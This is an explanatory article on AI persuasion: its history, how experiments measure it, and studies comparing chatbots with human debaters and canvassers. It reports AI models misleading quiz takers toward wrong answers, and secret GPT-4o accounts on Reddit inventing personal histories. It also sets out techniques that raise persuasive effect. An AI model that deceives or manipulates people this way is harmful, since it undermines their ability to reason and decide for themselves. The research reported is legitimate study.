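# Using AI to win arguments: how persuasive it is, what it does to the people argued with, and when to hold back

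## What it means to win an argument with AI

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do, usually through written conversation. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots such as ChatGPT every week, and most of these systems will argue for almost any ordinary position on request. So anyone can use one in a dispute with a landlord, a relative or a stranger online, or to persuade the voters of a whole district. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that, in text, AI now changes minds more than expert human persuaders do. Whether changing someone's mind counts as winning depends on the purpose of the argument.

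### Truth and victory

People argue both to find out what is true and to win. In Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue from about 380 BC, Socrates separates these aims by questioning Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of public speaking. Gorgias agrees that persuasion is "the chief end of rhetoric". Socrates points out that arithmetic teachers also persuade, since their pupils end up convinced about odd and even numbers. But those pupils gain knowledge, while a juror swayed by an orator gains only a belief, which, unlike knowledge, can be false.

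Gorgias accepts this and is rather proud of it. He says that if an orator and a physician competed before an assembly for the post of state physician, the physician "would have no chance". Socrates makes him concede that this works only on people who know no medicine. Socrates says he is as ready to lose an argument as to win one, because the loser may be rid of a false opinion, which is the greater gain.

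Gorgias has a good reply, though. He says he persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery they had refused when his brother, a physician, offered it. His skill at persuasion helped those patients because someone who knew medicine had decided what he should persuade them to do.

Arthur Schopenhauer wrote a manual on winning arguments, probably around 1830. The manuscript was found among his papers without headings, and publishers have issued it under several titles, including *Die Kunst, Recht zu behalten* ("The Art of Being Right"). In the English translation, *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer; the Art of Controversy*, he defines his subject as the art of disputing so as to hold one's own, whether one is right or wrong. He compares this to fencing, where the master does not ask who was right in the quarrel that led to the duel. Someone who is right can still lose, because if they offer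 a bad proof of a true claim and their opponent refutes the proof, bystanders will think the claim has been refuted too.

Schopenhauer mostly blames vanity for this, but he also offers a serious defence of stubbornness. People often abandon a true position because they don't think of the argument that would have saved it in time, so it makes sense to hold on and hope that the argument turns up. A chatbot weakens that excuse because it can supply the missing argument in seconds. This helps people who are right but slow to answer, and it is just as useful to people who are wrong. Schopenhauer thought skill in dispute was a natural gift that some people have more of than others, but anyone can now get it from a chatbot.

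### Who is involved, and how

An argument that uses AI can have four parties. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses an AI system to argue for its side. The AI system writes some or all of the messages. The target is the person whose beliefs or actions the deployer wants to change. There may also be an audience, which is often the real target in a public argument, since few people who argue on social media expect to change their opponent's mind. The persuader is whoever sends the persuasive messages, whether human or machine.

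When someone uses AI to win an argument, the person they are arguing with usually has not chosen to deal with an AI and may never learn that one was involved. This applies to a voter who texts with a campaign's bot and to a cousin who receives an AI-written paragraph during a family argument. Someone who asks a chatbot for the case against rent control, by contrast, knows that an AI is answering, can ask for the opposite case and can close the window.

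Deployers use AI in arguments in five main ways:

1. Coaching before a dispute: a tenant has a chatbot play the landlord and rehearses answers to the likely objections.
2. Writing one's replies: a man pastes his sister's message about their mother's care into a chatbot and sends back its answer as his own.
3. Asking a chatbot to rule on a quarrel: a user tags a chatbot under an opponent's post and asks whether the post is true.
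4. Running a bot that argues by itself: a campaign lets an AI system text with an undecided voter about a ballot measure.
5. Running many such bots: an influence operation gives several hundred of them names and faces and sends them into local discussion groups.

A coached tenant still does the talking, so the landlord is arguing with a well-prepared person. The sister believes she is arguing with her brother, but she is in effect arguing with a machine. When someone asks the AI for a ruling, it enters the argument openly as a judge, but the person asking can word the question in their own favor. Bots let one side argue with more people than the deployer would have time for. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already hold two-way text conversations with voters, and notes that users summon AI into public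 political debates.

The AI system in each case is now a language model, a computer program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. To predict well, it has to pick up grammar, many facts and the common forms of argument. At this stage it only continues the text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Further training, called post-training, shapes how it behaves. Developers show it examples of good answers, or score its answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score can reward helpfulness, but it can also reward changing people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models, including some post-trained specifically to persuade. A deployer who cannot afford any training can instead tell the model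 in writing which side to take.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people to support closing a city centre to private cars. They recruit 1,000 people and ask each to rate their agreement with the closure from 0 to 100. A random half then chat with an AI that argues for the closure. The other half have a control conversation of similar length on an unrelated topic, such as cooking. Then everyone rates their agreement again.

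Suppose both groups start at an average of 40. The people who heard the argument finish at 52, and the people who talked about cooking finish at 42. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two final averages, 10 percentage points. It is smaller than the full rise of 12 because the control group also rose by 2 without hearing the argument. People give slightly different answers when they are asked a question a second time.

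A different thousand people would have produced slightly different averages, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If individual ratings have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 25 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 500 is 25 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.6. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from 7 to 13. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. If an interval included zero, the chat might have had no effect.

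It is tempting to read a 10-point effect as "10% of people changed sides". That is almost always a mistake, as three imaginary groups of 100 people show:

| What happens | Average shift | People who cross the midpoint of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves from 20 to 30 | 10 points | 0 |
| Everyone moves from 45 to 55 | 10 points | 100 |
| Ten people move from 0 to 100, the rest stay put | 10 points | 10 |

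The number of converts depends on how many people started near the middle, and on whether many people move a little or a few move a lot. It can therefore look quite different from the average change in opinion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which 1,406 participants each had one conversation with an AI chatbot, either about universal basic income or about an unrelated topic. The chatbot argued against the participant's own view. It moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers converted the same answers into votes for or against, they estimated a change of 21 percentage points.

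The usual measure also doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. A chatbot that moves people ten points towards a falsehood scores the same as one that moves them ten points towards a fact. It measures persuasion, which was Gorgias's aim, and finding out whether the listeners learned anything takes a separate test.

### From Project Debater to "superhuman persuasion"

In 2012 IBM began work on Project Debater, a system meant to hold a live debate with a human champion. In June 2018 Project Debater argued for subsidising space exploration against Noa Ovadia, a former Israeli national champion. According to IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate*, most of the audience said afterwards that it had enriched their knowledge more than Ovadia had.

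Project Debater, IBM's debating system, made its official debut on 11 February 2019 in San Francisco against Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world championships. The motion was that governments should subsidise preschool. Both sides had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes and a closing statement of up to two. The audience voted before and after, and the winner was whoever drew more votes to their side. Natarajan won. Support for subsidies, which Project Debater defended, fell from 79% to 62%, and opposition rose from 13% to 30%, according to The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019). VentureBeat (2019) called the vote an apparent draw, with 17% moving each way, but both 17-point shifts in the published totals favoured Natarajan. Although Project Debater lost the vote, VentureBeat also reported that more than half the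 audience said it had enriched their knowledge, against about 20% for Natarajan.

It is harder to say how badly Project Debater lost to Natarajan. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues point out in *An autonomous debating system* (2021) that 79% of the audience already agreed with Project Debater's side, which left it only 21% to convince, while Natarajan had 87%. They still concluded that humans prevail at debate. Their system searched some 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, matched them against the opponent's speech, and assembled the results using templates and passages that people had written in advance. The team thought it implausible that a single model could do the whole job, but within a few years single language models were doing it.

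By 2020 a few writers on AI risk had begun to worry about what persuasive AI would do to the people it was used on. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, imagined software that would let a user "input any conclusion that you want to argue" and an intended audience, and get back the most convincing case for it. Dai warned that nobody could then join a discussion without risking having their values hijacked. Daniel Kokotajlo opened the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 essay *Persuasion Tools* with that warning and a reply from another writer, Benquo. The reply suggested that perhaps most people already live in that world, and sensibly ignore clever arguments in favour of signs that the speaker is on their side.

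Kokotajlo's list of possible tools included a chatbot that persuades people directly and a "coach" that reads the conversation and advises the user on what to say next. He labelled the essay speculation. He expected the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve as well, so that society's collective reasoning would get somewhat worse but not collapse. Even small gains worried him, and he thought a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal.

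A year later, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI researcher Beth Barnes argued that persuasion had been weak until then because persuaders had too little time with each person. Political canvassing seemed to have small effects at best, whereas friends and spouses probably influence people a good deal. No campaign can give every voter that much personal contact, but an AI companion could come close. Persuasion also suits machine learning because feedback is quick and cheap. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats, each ending with a report of their opinion. She also noted that these reports are a weak signal, since what people say they believe right after a chat may not be what they later believe or act on.

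Barnes gave a 15% chance that "highly competent persuasion" would be technically possible at least a year before AI that could plan over long periods. She meant a system with a 50% chance of getting a person who knew it might be lying to trust it over other sources for the next few days. She gave a 30% chance for an AI companion with the influence of a charismatic partner. She called the numbers "very made-up" and thought the whole threat was perhaps a tenth as large as the more standard danger of AI systems that pursue their own goals. She also knew of no scalable way to change political beliefs in very short interactions, though the basic income experiment has since changed people's stated views in a single chat.

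The idea reached a much wider public on 25 October 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. At the end of 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* declared him vindicated. Whether he was depends on how persuasion is measured, because a system can beat the best human persuaders in a ten-minute chat and still have little influence on people who never start one.

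Altman's own worry had changed by then. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he described a world in which everyone talks to the same model and it subtly convinces them of something without anyone intending it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, was less worried, saying that as a professor he found people "pretty hard to persuade".

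## How much more persuasive AI is than people

The chatbot that argued about basic income moved opinion by about 12 points, but we can't tell from that figure whether a person would have done better. To find out, researchers need to have some participants argue with a human about the same topic. Persuasive advantage is the AI's persuasive effect minus a human persuader's effect on the same task. If the chatbot in the city-centre example has an effect of 10 points and a human persuader has an effect of 5, the AI's advantage is 5 points.

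Researchers measure both effects against the same control group, so its result cancels out when they subtract one effect from the other. They can measure the advantage without a control group, but then they can't tell whether either persuader changed anyone's mind. The advantage also depends on who the humans are. A bored survey-taker is easier to beat than a world champion debater, and the human persuaders in the early experiments were often survey-takers.

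### Early contests

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate by text for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Each pair received one of 30 questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and the software assigned each person a side at random, whatever they believed. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Some opponents, human and AI, also saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing.

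When GPT-4 had the personal facts, participants had 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than in ordinary debates between two people. Odds, which are easily mistaken for probabilities, are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 40 of every 100 people who debate a human end up agreeing more with their opponent. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising them by 81% gives 1.21, which corresponds to about 55 people in 100, or 15 more than with a human opponent.

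Salvi and colleagues also said that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, which is the same result expressed as a probability (1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644). Suppose each person who debated GPT-4 were paired with someone who debated a human, and pairs who agreed with their opponents equally were ignored. The person who debated GPT-4 would agree with their opponent more in about 64 of every 100 remaining pairs, compared with 50 if GPT-4 and humans were equally persuasive. A simpler analysis put GPT-4's advantage at 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a 100-point scale.

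The human debaters were easy to outperform because their opponents tended to move away from the debaters' positions. Participants had to argue for a side themselves, and they drifted towards that side in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal facts about them. Part of GPT-4's advantage was that it overcame this drift. People who only have to listen may respond differently.

It is also unclear how much the personal facts helped. Without them, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% compared with a human, but the confidence interval ran from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher. Salvi and colleagues first reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, but withdrew that claim in their *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected P value is 0.07, meaning that if the facts made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this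 large about 7% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 beat ordinary people when it had the facts, but not that the facts were the reason. GPT-4 may have been more persuasive with longer replies, since its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage. According to an early version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), most of the debates had taken place by February 2024, more than a year before publication.

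Those human debaters earned nothing extra for winning. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid both quiz takers and human persuaders for success. Participants answered ten two-choice questions, ranging from trivia to forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer the researchers had assigned them to argue for, which was wrong on a random half of the questions.

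Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. Claude's advantage was 3.5 percentage points when arguing for the right answer and 10.3 when arguing for the wrong one. People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, compared with 62.4% when human persuaders argued for wrong answers and 55.1% when Claude did. These are percentages of answers, so they can't be compared directly with points on an opinion scale.

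Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly one point with each question, while the human persuaders did equally well throughout. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of those answers, they followed Claude only 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Rejecting a human's wrong answer made almost no difference to how often they followed that human later. People may trust a fluent stranger until the stranger proves unreliable. If so, experiments with a single conversation will overstate how persuasive AI is. Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. Its overall advantage over the first experiment's human persuaders was too small to distinguish from chance.

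Other experiments found no advantage. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) studied 200 people who discussed controversial policies in Hebrew, and found that AI and human partners changed their opinions by about the same amount. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the seven studies available by May 2025 that met its criteria. These had 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between AI and people, including the GPT-4 debates and the Claude quiz.

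Hedges' g makes results from different scales comparable by dividing each difference between AI and human persuasiveness by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The average g was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, that average is an AI advantage of half a point, and the interval runs from about one point behind to two points ahead.

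The average looks like a draw, but about three-quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025. In seven, people read a single message and couldn't reply. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed several features together, AI did much better in conversation than with single messages. However, they were estimating six numbers from 12 results, and they also found GPT-3 more persuasive than GPT-4, so this finding deserves little weight. Their average describes older models fairly well, but it doesn't show how a current model would do in conversation against someone who is good at persuading people.

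### The test against experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first titled *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*). Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments with 6,923 targets and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered each experiment, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

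In the first three experiments, targets chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader about one of ten British policy positions. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell targets which kind of persuader they had. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20.

The weakest human persuaders were 132 ordinary people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To find better amateurs, the team ran a four-round tournament over three weeks with 1,154 people. The team invited about the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part. It also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

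The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions by voting for those they expected to argue best. Every group except the random laypeople competed for a top prize of £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did against the AI.

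| Human persuaders | Pay per hour | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's advantage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 paid hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
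| Coached elite debaters | £30 | The same, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

AI was more persuasive than every class of human persuader. Its advantage over random laypeople was nearly twice its advantage over elite debaters, so earlier experiments with untrained participants would have made AI look more exceptional than it was. The canvassers did about as well as the tournament amateurs, which suggests that finding naturally persuasive people helps about as much as hiring experienced ones, at least for this task.

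Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the target. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, with a confidence interval (−0.5 to 2.5) that included zero.

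The table makes the gain from coaching look even smaller than it was. Its last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment, whereas the other rows use the AI's average across three experiments. The uncoached debaters trailed the AI in their own experiment by 6.0 points, and coaching narrowed that gap to 4.1. The gap with the coached debaters closed when the AI had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater.

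Because an average could hide a few people who were better than the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each of 275 human persuaders, with separate estimates for coached debaters before and after coaching. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average of 13.9 points in these experiments. The highest was 9.9, for a coached debater. The researchers had pulled each estimate towards the average for that person's group, because an elite debater, for example, had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure one person's skill precisely. Without that adjustment, three estimates were above the AI's by a margin that would normally count as significant, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI. There is therefore no sign that any of these people could beat the AI, though the experiments can't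 rule out a rare talent among them or elsewhere.

Human persuaders were no more persuasive in conversations where they said they had relied more on stories, the target's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These made up 71% of the human conversations, and AI's advantage over them was 6.0 points.

AI's advantage was largest with people who disagreed at the start. It was 8.7 points for targets at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th. Some of that difference may arise because people who already agree have less room to move, but in a dispute the deployer wants to reach the people who disagree. Knowledge about the issue made less difference. The advantage was 7.0 points for targets at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th. AI thus kept most of its advantage with better-informed targets, whereas Gorgias admitted that an orator could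 beat a physician only in front of people who knew no medicine.

### Donations, and how long the effects last

People give up nothing by changing a rating on a screen, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave each target a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

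Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, an advantage of 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). Claude got more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more.

This is better evidence than a rating, because the money was real and the canvassers were raising it for a cause they knew. But the targets were giving away part of a small bonus they had just received, while AppcoUK's past donors had given about £36 on average. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the paper overstates this result because decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary donations. The canvassers also had to type their appeals, which is probably not how most of them learned the job.

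In September 2026 the researchers contacted the targets again, and 2,782 of those in the first three experiments rated the same policy positions, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's advantage had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the charity experiment, targets received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it the targets gave.

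The small effect that remained suggests that targets weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that mere politeness would be unlikely to last for months. But about 85% of the AI's effect had gone, so a campaign that talked to voters once in the spring would have little effect left by the autumn. It would have to talk to them again or wait until just before the vote. The experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

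### Is this "superhuman persuasion"?

Sam Altman's phrase has no agreed meaning. In the loosest sense, an AI is superhuman if it persuades better than whichever people took part in the same experiment. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) used the word this way when it sorted studies by whether AI was inferior to people, on par with them or "superhuman". In July 2025 the news site PsyPost covered the GPT-4 debates under the headline *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*. The standard there was very low, because the humans in those debates were survey participants whose opponents tended to move away from their position.

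A stricter meaning is that AI does better than the best people at the same task, as chess programs do. The results against elite debaters come close to meeting this standard for short text conversations about policy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, supported the experiments. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on two years of studies with more than 80,000 participants and claims only that AI can outperform human experts at changing views in short text conversations.

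AI's advantage is much less reliable in persuasion than in chess, where a program beats a grandmaster in almost every game. If the change in opinion varies between people with a standard deviation of 25 points, an advantage of 4.6 points means that a randomly chosen person who talked to the AI would move further than one who talked to an elite debater only about 55% of the time. A campaign that holds 100,000 conversations can count on that difference, but a tenant who argues once with a landlord would hardly notice it.

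Claude was better than people at misleading quiz takers, but the quiz takers still rejected more than half of the wrong answers it argued for. Nothing in these experiments looks like superhuman persuasion in its most dramatic sense, where an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything.

Persuading an audience is also different from arguing well. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had 13 computer science students and nine AI systems debate under formal rules. Software tracked each side's commitments, and a debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. More than 3,000 people then compared excerpts and judged which speaker was more persuasive. They ranked all nine AI systems above all 13 students. Under the formal rules, however, the AI systems did substantially worse, and the students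 were competitive with them.

Robinson and colleagues used a small group of students and older models such as GPT-4o, and they asked readers to judge who sounded persuasive without measuring whether anyone changed their mind. A language model classified each sentence as a claim, a reason or a concession, so the formal results may contain errors. Even so, the readers' verdicts on who had won differed sharply from those reached by applying the formal rules.

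Linch uses a broader standard than any of these experiments and divides persuasive ability into four tiers. The lowest is the median person. The second is the median professional doing their own job, such as a salesperson selling or a diplomat negotiating. The third is the human peak, for which Linch's examples include Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion. The top tier is superhuman persuasion, which an AI reaches if it is meaningfully better than all of these in several important ways. Linch's best guess is that AI was between the median person and the median professional in autumn 2026.

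This rating seems at odds with AI's victories over world champions because Linch is judging a much wider set of abilities, including building relationships, holding the attention of a mass audience and inventing new ideologies. A 14-minute chat can't test any of these. Linch also gives more weight to AI persuasion's effects outside the laboratory, which appear small so far. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that leading AI systems are superhuman "on paper" but that this has not carried over into the real world.

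Few visible effects outside experiments could mean that AI systems persuade poorly there, but could also mean that most deployers have barely tried or that their messages reached people who didn't read them. Linch acknowledges that experiments may understate what AI can do, partly because ethics rules stop researchers from letting it lie freely. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o wrote arguments that paid raters placed at about the 78th percentile of human ones from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that when researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts using GPT-4o on the forum itself, the accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users. Some of the accounts invented personal histories, including one of rape. The first percentile is a rating of quality and the second measures success in changing minds, so we can't tell from the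 gap between them how much the lying helped.

Linch's estimate is therefore reasonable for AI's influence in the world in 2026, but it is too low for AI's skill in text conversations that people have agreed to have, because direct comparisons with professionals contradict it.

### What remains untested

Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text conversations. People might catch up with AI face to face, where they can use tone of voice, a pause or a handshake, and where an AI that has to speak can't deliver a page of argument at once. The evidence the researchers cite for this is mixed. Political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing, and one large study found that skilled, non-judgmental listening made video calls no more persuasive. Neither finding comes from a contest between a person and an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also didn't include experienced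 negotiators, salespeople or politicians, who might do better than debaters and canvassers.

The persuaders and targets were also strangers. People often argue with someone they know, and a message from a friend or a doctor can be more persuasive than one from a stranger. An AI arguing under its own name might be less persuasive than such a person. But a man who sends his sister an AI-written reply combines the AI's arguments with his own standing in the family. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human side, so their results can't show how persuasive that combination is, or how a debater would do with an AI suggesting answers during the conversation. The coaching differed from such live help because the debaters had to remember what they had learned.

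Nobody in the experiments had more than £1 at stake, and people may examine an argument more closely when they have more to lose by accepting it. Hackenburg and colleagues say the results could differ for voting, making large or regular donations, and following public health advice.

Finally, every target had agreed to take part for about £12 an hour and could leave only after the second exchange. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, and a landlord who gets a message that long from a tenant can stop reading after the first line.

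## Why AI wins: many claims, quickly made

AI's long replies might put off a landlord, but they seem to be a large part of why it beat the debaters. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The leading explanation of AI's advantage is that writing so much so quickly lets it fit more claims into a conversation than a person can. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, whether or not they are true. "Rents in this street rose by 9% last year" counts as one because someone could look it up, but "Tenants deserve more respect" doesn't.

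### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

The idea came out of earlier experiments by some of the same researchers. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The three experiments produced more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. In total, 42,357 different people took part. The paper's abstract gives a total of 76,977 because it adds up the participants in each experiment, and many people took part in more than one.

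Conversation itself made a difference. When people read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5, it had an effect of 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points further. The researchers also compared different versions of the AI:

| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.6 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 (indistinguishable from zero) |
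| Selecting the most promising of several draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same selection, company-trained models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Open models are those that anyone can download and train further. The company-trained models, such as GPT-4o and Grok 3, had already been post-trained by their developers.

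The researchers measured a model's size by the computation used in its initial training. Each tenfold increase adds about 1.6 points, so a gain of 3.2 would take a hundred times as much computation. Among company-trained models, the larger ones weren't reliably more persuasive. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes the two as the same size. The difference came from OpenAI's post-training, which outsiders can't inspect.

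Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of post-training to make models more persuasive. Training open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment barely helped. The second method used a separate model, trained on 56,283 conversations, to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted 12 or more replies, and the person saw only the one predicted to shift their opinion most.

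With this selection, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. The paper's headline figure, that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, probably comes from this result. The company-trained models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for selection to make much difference.

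The model's instructions mattered too. In each conversation it followed one of eight sets of instructions. One just told it to be persuasive. Others told it to use facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the other person's moral values, or draw out that person's views before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing. Facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the instruction to be persuasive. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction. Human persuaders in the later experiments also did no better with stories and careful listening than with facts, so the weaker results may not be due to people finding AI less empathetic.

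Personalisation added only 0.4 points (confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6). The researchers tried giving the model the person's initial rating and the reasons for it, training models on conversations that included facts such as age, gender and party, and letting the selection model use those facts. None of these added more than a point.

AI can tailor an argument. Dolan, who covered the GPT-4 debates for PsyPost, quotes a researcher as saying that GPT-4 presented a basic income to Republicans as a source of economic growth and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. But tailoring helps only if an argument that persuades one person fails with another, and the small gain it brings suggests that mostly the same arguments work on everyone. An AI also learns the target's objections during a conversation, so it may get little from a file of personal facts that it wouldn't soon find out.

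The team had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in every conversation to see what the more persuasive versions had in common. Professional fact-checkers' counts for a sample of conversations correlated closely with GPT-4o's (0.87, where 1 is perfect). The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when its instructions emphasised facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with a persuasive gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all versions of the AI, and 75% among company-trained models.

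The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Selecting the best draft made open models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims account for about a third of a point. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as better claims or better timing.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI could be if a deployer combined the most effective model, instructions and training. The average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation under these conditions, compared with 5.6 in an average conversation.

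### Slowing the AI down

Claim density might explain why some AI systems are more persuasive than others without explaining why AI beats people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this by removing the AI's advantage in throughput, the rate at which it produces text. The researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of the elite debaters in their first experiment.

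Making the AI wait was easy, and its delays averaged 92 seconds. Controlling the length of its replies was harder because some models wrote more than instructed and others wrote less. The team recalculated each model's target length every day, shortening it if the model's replies had been too long so far. Over 1,396 conversations, the AI averaged 55 words per reply.

The unconstrained AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the constrained AI tied with them (estimated difference 0.0, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The constraint cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 but hardly changed the number of exchanges (6.5 without it and 6.4 with it), so the unconstrained AI hadn't won by keeping people talking longer.

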